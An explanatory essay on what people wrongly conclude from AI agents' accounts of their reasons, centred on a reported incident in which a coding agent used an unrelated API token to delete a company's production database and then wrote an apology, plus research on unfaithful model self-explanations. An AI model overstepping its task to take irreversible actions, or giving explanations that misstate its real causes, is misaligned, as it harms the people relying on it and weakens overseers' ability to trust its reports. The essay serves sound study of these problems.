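# What people wrongly conclude from an AI agent's account of its reasons

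## What a reason explanation is and what listeners take from it

When people explain what someone did, they usually cite what that person wanted and believed, as in "she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain." Engineers now build robots and software agents that explain themselves in the same way. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending requests to other software. When asked why it took an action, it answers in fluent first-person prose. Psychologists and computer scientists study what people conclude from such answers and how far the answers justify those conclusions.

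PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another key and found an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give orders to another, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also carried authority over everything else the company kept with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent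 used the token to send one request deleting a storage volume, and within nine seconds the live database and its backups were gone.

Crane used a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories and calendars. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, and Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). Before the recovery, Crane had asked the agent why it had deleted the data.

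### The written account

Crane published the reply word for word and called it a confession. It opens with an instruction, in capitals, never to guess, and continues, "and that's exactly what I did." The sentence reports that the agent broke a rule, but it shows only that the rule's text was available to the model when it composed the reply. Readers easily make the further assumption that the agent had the rule in mind when it acted and so knew better.

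The agent then wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. This is a report of a belief, which is the hardest part of the account to check because a log of commands does not record beliefs. In ordinary speech, someone who guesses knows they are unsure, so the reader infers that the agent chose to go ahead despite doubt, perhaps recklessly. But a program can issue a wrong command without any such doubt.

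In three short sentences, the agent says it did not verify, did not check whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments, and did not read Railway's documentation. A full log could confirm each of these omissions. The reader is tempted to conclude that the agent knows how to do these checks, since a person who can name the checks they skipped generally knows how to carry them out.

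The agent next quotes a system rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program for tracking versions of code. The agent had deleted the volume through a cloud provider's interface, not with a git command, so the rule as quoted does not cover the deletion. The agent then extends the rule by calling a volume deletion "far worse than a force push" (a git command that overwrites shared code history) and adds that Crane never asked for a deletion. The extension is sensible, and a human colleague would probably have made it. But it appears in a reply written after the deletion, so a reader who concludes that the agent already understood the rule this way beforehand is making an assumption.

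The agent went on to write that it "decided to do it on my own" to fix the credential problem, when it "should have asked you first". The first half gives a goal, but "decided" also suggests that the agent weighed alternatives, which nothing in the text shows. The second half sounds like remorse, which in a person is some evidence of reform, but apologizing doesn't change a language model's weights.

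The last part of the reply is the line that made the headlines, "I violated every principle I was given", with four items under it. Only two of them, guessing and acting unasked, match rules that the reply quotes. Another item, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent knew its rules and broke them, because an agent that did not understand its action was not knowingly defying anything.

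Crane treated the whole statement as testimony: "This is the agent on the record, in writing." Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* objected that a chatbot cannot confess and that nobody should expect one to assign blame accurately for a disaster it took part in. Such apologies are common. A Replit agent that wiped a user's database in July 2025 said it had panicked and called the loss "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, covered another deletion and apology that September.

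There is some evidence that fluent self-criticism reveals little about the system that produces it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and had the models match each answer to its author. After many of the sessions, Lee revealed the correct matches and asked what had led the model to its choices. One model, DeepSeek V4, named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate of the six when it saw the answers without context, with 23% right where random matching gives a third, and the most confident, at 88% on average. Three short texts on one topic make a narrow test, but the results show that a model can criticize its own reasoning articulately and still judge poorly.

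Over-attribution is crediting an agent with a capacity, trait or intention beyond what the evidence supports. Readers of the PocketOS reply do this when they conclude that the agent knew the rules (ability), is sorry (character) or chose to guess (intent).

### One deletion, explained twice

A reason explanation accounts for an action by citing the beliefs and goals that the speaker says the agent acted on. The usual analysis comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science work on the subject, describes his view that giving a reason explanation means treating the action as intentional. It also means assuming that the agent saw its situation in a certain way, and that what it saw gave it grounds to act. The reasons may be desires, beliefs or "valuings", Malle's word for likes and dislikes.

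People give reasons in about three of four explanations of intentional acts, according to figures from Malle cited in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024). Otherwise they may describe the background that gave rise to the reasons (he was raised to be thrifty) or the factors that let the action succeed (she had a key). Background explanations can make the agent seem less rational and less in control than reason explanations do. The form of an explanation can therefore change how a listener sees the agent, even when every statement in it is true.

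A reason explanation of the deletion is that the agent removed the volume because it wanted to clear the credential error and believed that the removal would do so and would affect only staging.

A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same behavior by its causes in the system, such as inputs, code, training or permissions. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab supplied most of the material for one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A long-lived token on the user's disk gave access to the entire account, the broadest of the four levels Railway offers. The model's context contained the task, the error and the rules, and its output included a delete request. An old endpoint of Railway's interface ran such requests immediately, although the dashboard delayed the same action for 48 hours. The deletion then cascaded to the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens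 cannot be limited by purpose or environment, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

Neither man's account identifies what in the model made a delete request more likely than a question to the user. The mechanistic explanation has a gap at exactly the point where the reason explanation is most specific, and this goes some way to explaining why people reach for reasons. Abdelwahab did so too. He wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and shortly afterwards called it a next-word predictor. The combination makes sense as as-if attribution, which means describing a system as having beliefs or goals without holding that it really has them. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" turns the habit into a method of prediction.)

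### Where an agent's reasons come from

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason identifies what produced the behavior. It depends heavily on how the system generates its stated reasons, and there are four common ways to do this.

Some agents run on an explicit program of goals and beliefs, so software can extract their reasons directly from it. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built such an explainer and illustrated it with an academic who wants coffee. The academic can get bad coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, use a colleague Ann's good machine when she is in her office, or buy the best coffee at a shop. To answer "why did you go to the shop?", the algorithm goes through the tree of goals and the record of actions. It returns the condition that made the shop possible (I had money), the condition that ruled out the office (Ann was away) and the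 preference that ruled out the kitchen (I prefer this coffee to that). The agent used these same conditions and this preference to make its choice, so the answer is faithful by construction.

Designers can also write an agent's reasons in advance and attach them to its behaviors. The accuracy of these explanations then depends on the designer's knowledge and candor, and the robot may not understand what it is saying. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues give the example of a robot that greets people with "Hi, how are you?" but cannot answer when someone asks it the same question.

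Language models often generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace becomes input to everything the model generates after it, so it can be one of the answer's causes. It can also omit or misstate the answer's causes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reviews work finding that explanations may be unfaithful whether a model produces them before or after its answer.

Crane received an explanation that the model generated afterwards, on request. When a user types "why did you do that?", the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the instructions, the commands, the error messages, any reasoning trace that the software has kept, and the question. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this computation is separate from the one that chose the action. Information about the true cause may be somewhere in the network,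 but the second computation won't necessarily use it. The model can instead assemble a plausible story from the transcript, as could an outsider who had read the same log.

Eftekharizadeh measured the gap by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen as they did, three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh cautions that a cause may influence an explanation without being mentioned in it, and the study's internal tests did not settle whether this happened.

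Programmers had much the same argument in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News thread Crane opened. One commenter held that the model no longer had access to its state from when it acted and could only create reasons afterward from what the context recorded. Others replied, with some justification, that people do this too. In the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues, participants picked one of two photographs, the experimenters secretly swapped it for the other, and many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. These false accounts were coherent, and as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the researchers could catch them only because they had recorded the original choice independently.

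"Need not draw on the cause" is weaker than "cannot". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept directly into models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In another test Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. The model disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended, which indicates that it was consulting its earlier internal states as well as the transcript. (Lindsey had written the word both times, so the claim of intention was false.)

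The models still failed most of the time in these experiments. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate, it changes when the internal state changes, and the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The PocketOS reply does not demonstrate introspection by that standard, even if every sentence in it is true, because a model could have written all of it from the log and the rules.

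### Trust and reliance

Malle and colleagues treat trust as an expectation. Competence trust is the expectation that an agent can do the task, and good-faith trust is the expectation that it is honest and means well by the user. A person can lose one and keep the other. After 24 April, Crane had good reason to doubt the agent's competence, yet he presented its reply as proof of what had gone wrong, which assumes that the agent was candid and had something accurate to report. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, noted that Crane's version relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

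People also extend trust in one ability to other abilities. Malle and colleagues write that people who see a robot tutor a child will tend to assume it would notice the child choking on a toy, because in humans the two abilities go together. Similarly, people may assume that an agent that can recite the rules it broke is able to apply them before acting.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior, such as taking the agent's advice, approving its command, or leaving it to work alone. Overreliance means acting on an agent's output when it is wrong. A programmer may say in a survey that coding agents are unreliable and still let one run commands without approval because checking each of them is tedious. Another may trust the agent but review everything because the employer insists. Malle and colleagues describe a similar split between what people explicitly believe about a robot's mind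 and how they spontaneously react to it. An experiment in which an explanation raises trust ratings therefore doesn't show that people will follow more bad advice.

Defenders of reason explanations say that citing a complex agent's beliefs and goals is the most useful way to help people understand it and predict what it will do. Critics say that these explanations lead people to attribute competence, stable goals, honesty or guilt to the agent when the explanation gives no evidence of them. The critics argue that people therefore trust the agent too much or blame the wrong party when it fails.

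## The case for explaining agents by their beliefs and goals

Few people who depend on a complex machine can work out from its parts what it will do. Those who defend explaining agents by their beliefs and goals suggest reasoning from these instead, and they think such an explanation can be good enough even if it describes nothing that happens inside the machine.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

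The theory behind this view comes from Dennett, who described three strategies, or "stances," for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. This is possible in principle for anything, but for a chess computer it would mean calculating the flow of electrons after each key press. Someone taking the design stance skips the physics and assumes the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. For the chess computer, that still means following millions of lines of code after every move.

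The intentional stance takes much less work. The observer treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) applies this to a chess computer, whose beliefs cover the positions of the pieces and the legal moves, and whose goal is to win. An opponent can rank the 20 or 30 available moves from wisest to most foolish and expect the computer to play one of the top four. Four moves picked at random would include the computer's actual move only 13 to 20% of the time, so a competent player can do much better than chance without seeing any code.

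Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance an intentional system. The predictions are useful if they are worth the effort of making them, and voluminous if the same few beliefs and goals yield predictions across many situations. One lucky guess about a falling rock therefore doesn't make the rock an agent. In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett adds that a system qualifies "whatever its innards", so an observer can treat a chess computer as if it wants to win without settling whether it really wants anything.

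That definition may let in too much. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers a thermostat that closes a switch because it "perceived" a temperature below 65 degrees, "wanted" 65 and "thought" that closing the switch would get it there. A single simple mechanism explains every case, so the mental words add nothing. Bennett therefore also requires the stance to reveal a unity that a mechanistic view misses. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. Saying that it is looking for food shows what these movements have in common, which physiology is unlikely to do. A coding agent seems to pass this test. It may fix a failing program by editing a file, installing a package or changing a setting, and the commands have little in common except their purpose.

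The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a system that understands nothing can still behave correctly. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. Any intelligence it shows, he argued, belongs to its programmers. Someone who defends explaining agents by their beliefs and goals can accept all of this, because the prediction that the machine will reply sensibly is still correct. But Block's objection does count against concluding that the machine understands what it says, or that it could handle a conversation longer than the ones it has stored.

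A limitation that matters more in practice is that goals predict ends better than means. In 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, the commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Someone ranking the moves by human standards would not have predicted it, but would have been right to predict that the program would find a way to win. Goals are useful to know because an agent can change its means and still reach the same end. If the usual road is closed, a driver who intends to get home will take another, so an observer who knows the intention can predict the arrival but not necessarily the route. If Crane had known that his agent wanted to clear a credential error, he could have predicted that it would keep trying, but hardly that it would delete a storage volume.

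### When a reason is good enough

Dennett's theory is about prediction. Zerilli asks what people such as a prisoner refused parole or an applicant refused a loan need to know to judge whether a machine's decision was justified. He focuses on systems that learn from labeled examples, in particular neural networks. His argument has three main premises.

The argument starts from the premise that a scoring program that takes over a parole officer's work affects the same rights, so by default it should meet the same standard of explanation. People accept explanations from human officials that cite beliefs and desires. If a judge says she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, nobody also asks how her brain produced the decision. Zerilli adds that the brain is opaque in much the same way as a deep network, because in both, so many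 processes act at once that no simpler description captures how they interact. Opacity alone is therefore no reason to hold the machine to a higher standard.

Zerilli treats this parity as a presumption that special circumstances can defeat. A critic might say that the circumstances are always special, because people know from their own lives how reasons lead other people to act and have no such experience of networks. But Zerilli's next premise does not depend on parity. He argues that an explanation is often enough to judge a decision if it has belief-desire form and tracks the system's behavior.

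Explaining an agent by its beliefs and goals keeps the explanation short. Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could publish brain scans of every member at the crucial moments before the vote, or it could say that it wants to safeguard recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to protect them. Only the short statement gives residents reasons they can dispute. An explanation tracks a system if someone who has it can predict, significantly better than chance, what the system will do with given inputs, including new ones. Zerilli requires both the belief-and-goal form and tracking, because a perfect simulation of the system would predict every decision without showing anyone why it was made, and a story that predicts nothing gives no grounds for thinking that the factors it cites made any difference.

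He puts the link between explaining and predicting in two lines:

f(objective, environment) = policy

f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

An observer predicts an agent's behavior by starting from its aims and circumstances and working out its policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. To explain the agent's behavior, the observer reasons back from what it did to its aims and circumstances. The observer can then test that explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do next. Usually, more than one set of aims and beliefs could have led to the same act, so an explanation that fits one decision perfectly may fail on the next.

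Zerilli requires the forecasts to be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons human officials give. He concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithful human reasons are, but he sees no basis for expecting machines' reasons to be less faithful, partly because he thinks the systems he discusses are too simple to deceive anyone.

Zerilli's last premise is that an explanation can idealize heavily, without being faithful to the system's inner workings, as long as it tracks behavior. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that explanations of this kind do not match what the original model computes. Zerilli himself raises a difficult case, in which a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation of its scores cites race. He calls this explanation misleading in some measure but valuable if it predicts the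 scores. It would predict them across the actual prison population. But if someone changed only the race on a prisoner's file, the score would stay the same, because the model does not use that entry. A prisoner preparing an appeal would want to know that the explanation predicts the scores without describing how the model produces them.

### A parole score worked through

Zerilli's main example is a network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 input variables, through three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. The inputs are analogous to beliefs about a particular prisoner. What the network learned in training, which it stores as connection weights, is analogous to general beliefs about prisoners. Zerilli supposes that these general beliefs come to three rules:

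- If the offense is more serious than category 8 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the number of past episodes is above a certain limit, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low; otherwise it is high.

Suppose a well-behaved first-time offender is 18 and has committed a category 7 offense, on a seriousness scale of 1 to 10. The seriousness rule gives low risk because the category is not above 8 and the offender is not over 21, and either fact alone would have been enough. A first-time offender should also fall below any sensible limit on past episodes, and good behavior points to low risk too. An observer can therefore predict a low score without knowing anything about the weights.

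The example works because all three rules give the same result. If the prisoner is 30 and the offense is category 9, the seriousness rule gives high risk while the other two still give low, and the list doesn't show which rule takes priority. The explanation would also have to include how much each rule counts, which would make it longer. Zerilli admits that the example is simplistic, and that when many features contribute equally to an outcome, a short list may predict badly and a complete one may be unreadable.

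As evidence that short lists can work, he cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's study of a risk tool that uses 137 variables. The study found that a classifier using two of them, age and previous convictions, matched the tool's accuracy in forecasting who would reoffend. He takes this to show that those two variables are enough to predict the tool, which is a slightly different claim, because reproducing the score the tool gives each person is harder than matching its accuracy.

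The example is more convincing about what a prisoner could do with knowledge of such beliefs. Zerilli says that if the tool associated Hispanic heritage, or a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality, knowing this would be enough to challenge the legality of the score. He makes the same point with a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It believes that snow means wolf" is a reason explanation, and it makes the system look foolish. Such explanations don't always make a machine look good, but they give a person with the relevant knowledge something specific to reject.

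Goals explain less in these cases. Saying that a parole scorer's goal is to assign a risk score adds little to a description of what it does, and Zerilli concedes that such goals are rather trivial. An observer can learn more from the goals of agents that choose their own steps toward a result, so his argument may suit them better in this respect. But listing what a large language model has learned is harder than writing three rules about prisoners.

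Zerilli also identifies cases where reasons are not enough. Engineers who have to repair a malfunction or improve a system need an explanation at the design level, as Railway's did after the PocketOS deletion. A reason can also be clear but impossible to assess. A medical system might find that patients with asthma recover better from pneumonia, which sounds absurd without the further fact that hospitals treat those patients more aggressively. He also accepts that an explanation with no mention of beliefs or goals can justify a decision equally well if it is brief and predictive. His argument therefore shows that reason explanations are often adequate, but not that they are better than a short mechanistic explanation where one exists.

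### What people expect of a machine

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2017 argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behavior. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) starts from the same premise. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf restate the resulting proposal that robots should explain their intentional actions by giving reasons in terms of beliefs and desires.

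The proposal requires a lot of the machine. It must first separate its intentional actions from accidents, because people expect reasons for intentional actions and causes for accidents. A robot that accidentally drops a cup, for example, should report that its gripper slipped. The machine must then pick out the few reasons that matter to the listener, who often wants to know why it did not do something else. It must also describe objects in terms a person can recognize, although its sensors register the world differently from human eyes. The PocketOS agent failed at the first of these tasks, because its reply left unclear whether the deletion was intentional or accidental.

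People would attribute reasons to an agent even if it gave none. This weakens an obvious objection to de Graaf and Malle, that people expect many things they should not get. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man distracted a Pepper robot and moved a ball from under one cup to another. Of these viewers, 19% explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed the man was deceiving it, though such robots arguably cannot form beliefs about other minds. In a later bargaining task, those same viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot. Thellman and de Graaf conclude that robots need explanations, or some other intervention, to help people attribute the right mental states. On this view, a stated reason can correct the explanation a viewer has already started to form, provided the stated reason is accurate.

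Some defenders go further and say that as-if attribution is the only workable strategy for ordinary users in everyday social settings. Someone without training cannot follow the mathematics of a conversational agent, and knowing its general purpose does not help much in predicting what it will say next. Treating it as if it had intentions uses a skill that people have practiced since infancy. They don't extend the claim to every machine. Dealing with a robot lawnmower takes little social reasoning, so thinking of it as a mechanism works well enough, and when a robot vacuum crashes, asking what it wanted doesn't help. Users need to be able to switch between the two ways of thinking.

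The same defenders answer the charge that machines deceive people by seeming to have intentions. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes signals that suggest a capacity the machine lacks from signals that hide a capacity it has, such as secretly recording its user, and he considers the second kind more dangerous. The defenders think it is ethical to design a machine to seem intentional as long as people know what they are dealing with before the interaction begins. They hold the companies behind the machine responsible for making sure people know this, since a company can use a machine to deceive people even if the machine intends nothing. The ethical half of their position therefore depends on whether disclosure works, which experiments can test.

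### What people like in an explanation

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested which explanations people give and prefer for an autonomous car's behavior. They compared three kinds of explanation. Teleological explanations cite a purpose, goal or desire, so they include reason explanations. Mechanistic explanations cite what influenced the car, and counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise.

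In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows for a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. For each animation, participants described what the car did, explained why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and described changes that would make it act differently. Half of the participants read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". Participants weren't asked to mention purposes when describing what the car did, but 138 of those 361 descriptions (38%) contained wording such as "in order to" or "wait to".

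The researchers then recruited 382 other people to rate the explanations, but not the plain descriptions, and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each rater saw 13 explanations of one animation and judged on five-point scales whether each was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These three ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. Raters also judged separately whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car and when not to. The estimates below compare teleological and mechanistic prompts with the counterfactual prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

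| Prompt given to the writer | Effect on quality | Effect on the trust item |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

These effects are small, and asking for purposes did no better than asking for influences. For the corner scene, raters gave 4.8 to an explanation that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", and 4.78 to one that cited the waiting pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn. They gave only 2.06 to "It just followed the directions", which was also an answer to the teleological prompt.

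The defenders get better support from raters' judgments of how far each explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. These judgments predicted ratings of quality and trust better than anything else the raters judged, whichever prompt the writer had answered. When Gyevnar and colleagues removed them from their statistical model of quality, the fit was worse (14,262 on an index where lower is better) than when they removed mentions of other road users (14,108) or of road layout and traffic law (14,139). However, the same people supplied both sets of ratings, so part of the link may come from raters who liked an explanation and marked it up on every scale.

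Gyevnar and colleagues also found that explanations of a "self-driving car" and of a "car" scored alike, both on quality and on how much purpose the raters saw in them. They conclude that people readily ascribe beliefs and desires to autonomous vehicles. That seems right for the people who wrote the explanations, but it's less clear for the raters, because the questions about quality and trust always called the car self-driving. No rater judged the same explanation as being about a human driver, so the study can't rule out that people apply a different standard to explanations that ascribe purpose to machines.

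All of this evidence concerns which explanations people like. Gyevnar and colleagues explicitly leave open whether teleological explanations provide predictive gain, which is how much better an observer predicts an agent's behavior in new cases after reading its explanation. Earlier work by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne gives some reason for caution. People who saw an algorithm decide whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones, and Gyevnar and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations also help users predict a system. The preference may have changed in the driving study because driving is more complicated than a blood-alcohol rule. That study supports de Graaf and Malle on what people expect, but it doesn't directly support Dennett and Zerilli, whose case depends on prediction.

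### Do people expect a machine to be rational?

Dennett's method assumes that an agent does roughly what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), questioned whether even humans meet this condition. People often reason badly. In the Wason selection task, for example, they have to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a simple rule, and most choose wrongly. We still say that they have beliefs about the cards, so we don't treat ideal rationality as a requirement for having beliefs.

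Dennett can answer that he claims only that a little reasoning from the right beliefs and desires will predict the action in many instances, not all. He also declines to define rationality, saying only that it isn't perfect logical consistency and doesn't require believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. This protects the method from Stich's examples but makes it less precise. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that two observers could agree on a robot's beliefs and goals but disagree about its most rational action, and so predict different things.

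Another reply, which applies only to machines, is that designers do not normally give robots the option of behaving irrationally, so strange behavior suggests a fault and the user should then switch to thinking about mechanisms. This is good advice for a chess computer, but it is less helpful for a language-model agent that works sensibly through a routine task and then deletes a database, because the user learns of the need to switch only after the data is gone.

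Datteri's own objection is more basic than Stich's. He argues that the intentional stance combines two assumptions, that the system has beliefs and desires and that it acts rationally on them, and that people can make one without the other. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. An observer may say that it believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen and wants to recharge. These attributions alone are "idle" for prediction, because the observer can't use them to predict where the robot will go without also assuming that it does what makes sense in light of them. Someone who thought the robot always did the least sensible thing could attribute the same beliefs to it and expect it to turn away from the kitchen. Similarly, a pedestrian may think that an approaching car wants to avoid hurting people but still step back, doubting that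 it will act on that desire.

If many users are like this pedestrian, the defenders' case is much weaker, because people would accept talk of beliefs and goals without using it to make predictions. The usual measurements can't show how many users are like this. The InStance questionnaire presents 34 scenes with the humanoid robot iCub, each with a mental and a non-mental description. In a card-game scene, participants choose whether iCub was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards or was unbalanced for a moment. Datteri objects that picking "cheat" doesn't show whether a participant expects iCub to pursue its aims sensibly.

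He also describes how an observer could fill the gap by relying on a regularity, such as "if it wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns toward that room", without any view on whether this is rational. That is enough to predict the vacuum cleaner on an ordinary day. A defender can accept this and keep most of the position, since the prediction still uses beliefs and desires. But the observer now has to learn the regularities for each kind of machine, and Dennett's method was appealing because a single assumption would work for all of them. A reason explanation for one action does not supply the regularity either. "I turned because I wanted to recharge" links a desire to an act once, and the listener has to assume that the link will hold next time.

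People may well make that assumption without prompting. György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its destination. Other infants saw the ball take the same curved path when the obstacle was out of the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants who had watched the ball avoid it were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curve than when it went straight, as if they expected it to take the shortest route. The experiment tested only infants, and rationality in it meant no more than taking an efficient path. Datteri suggests adapting such tasks to robots to test whether people expect a machine to act sensibly on the goals they attribute to it.

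## The case that such explanations claim too much

Critics can accept that people like explanations citing beliefs and goals, and find them easy to use. They object to what people go on to conclude. Someone who reads "I should have asked you first" learns a little about one action but may come away with a view of the agent's whole character. No single critic sets out the full case, but their objections fit together into an argument with five premises:

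1. Listeners hear a reason explanation as testimony from an agent that knows its own reasons.
2. When a person gives such testimony, it supports conclusions about that person's ability, values and future conduct.
3. It supports those conclusions because of certain facts about people, and these facts may not hold of an AI agent.
4. Listeners draw the same conclusions about the agent anyway.
5. People who act on these conclusions cause harm, by trusting the agent too much or blaming the wrong party.

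If all five are true, reason explanations from AI agents lead people to beliefs that the explanations don't support, and someone pays for it.

### Which premises need evidence

The claim that listeners hear testimony (premise 1) is psychological, so only evidence about listeners can establish it. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests why it might be true. For most of history only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so people plausibly learned to assume a mind behind fluent words. First-person wording may strengthen that assumption. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such wording does not establish that anyone is having experiences, but human-like cues can still shape what users believe. Neither point fully supports the premise, since a listener could assume there is a mind without assuming that it knows why it acted.

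Premise 2 is partly conceptual. Testimony supports a conclusion only if the speaker is in a position to know and is likely to be sincere. Whether people meet this condition is an empirical question. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments did not, since they explained choices they had not made. But critics can grant that people are unreliable about their own reasons, because they need only the weaker claim that what people say about their actions is informative about them. For example, a colleague who apologizes for deleting a database remembers doing it, has to face the team the next morning, and can learn from it.

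Premise 3 combines a conceptual point, that testimony depends on such facts, with an empirical one, that they may not hold for an AI agent. Whether they hold will differ between systems. The coffee-seeking agent of Winikoff and colleagues draws its reasons from the program that chose its action, so in that respect it is better placed than most people to report them. For language models the question is open. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a split between researchers who see signs of real self-monitoring and others who suspect sophisticated pattern recognition. Because the premise is only that the facts may not hold, it gives listeners a reason to look for further evidence but does not show that their conclusions are wrong.

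Premises 4 and 5 need experiments, and the one about harm also needs a comparison. Viewers of the Pepper robot attributed beliefs to it without being given any explanation, so critics have to show that reason explanations make over-attribution worse, or that a mechanistic explanation would do less harm.

Zerilli treats an explanation as something to test by prediction, not as testimony, so his defense of reason explanations avoids much of this criticism. But the critics are worried about people who never test the explanations they are given.

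### When a conclusion is unwarranted

How far an explanation supports a conclusion depends on how much more likely the explanation is if the agent has the trait in question than if it lacks it. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

P(explanation | trait) / P(explanation | no trait)

The vertical bar means "given". By Bayes' rule, listeners should multiply their earlier odds for the trait by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An inference from an explanation to a trait is unwarranted when the listener's confidence moves further than the ratio justifies, or moves in the wrong direction.

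Suppose an agent that will ask before deleting anything next time apologizes fluently after 95% of its mistakes, and an agent that won't ask does so after 90%. (These percentages are invented.) A fluent apology is then about 1.06 times as likely from the first agent as from the second (0.95/0.90). A listener who was 50% confident that the agent would ask should be 51.4% confident after hearing one apology, which is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90). Reaching 90% would take 41 independent apologies, and repeated apologies from one model are not independent.

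For a human colleague the figures might be 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4, which would raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. People already make this kind of adjustment for each other, and few of us think better of a call-center worker for reading an apology from a script. The test therefore gives a low score to any apology that would have come anyway, whether from a person or a machine.

The ratio depends on both the explanation and the conclusion drawn from it, so one reply can be good evidence for some conclusions and nearly worthless for others. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments. Suppose an agent writes this 90% of the time when it skipped the check, but 5% of the time when it made the check, because the log in front of it would show the command. The ratio is then 18, and a listener who started at 50%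 can be about 95% sure that the agent skipped the check, but has learned almost nothing about whether it will do so again.

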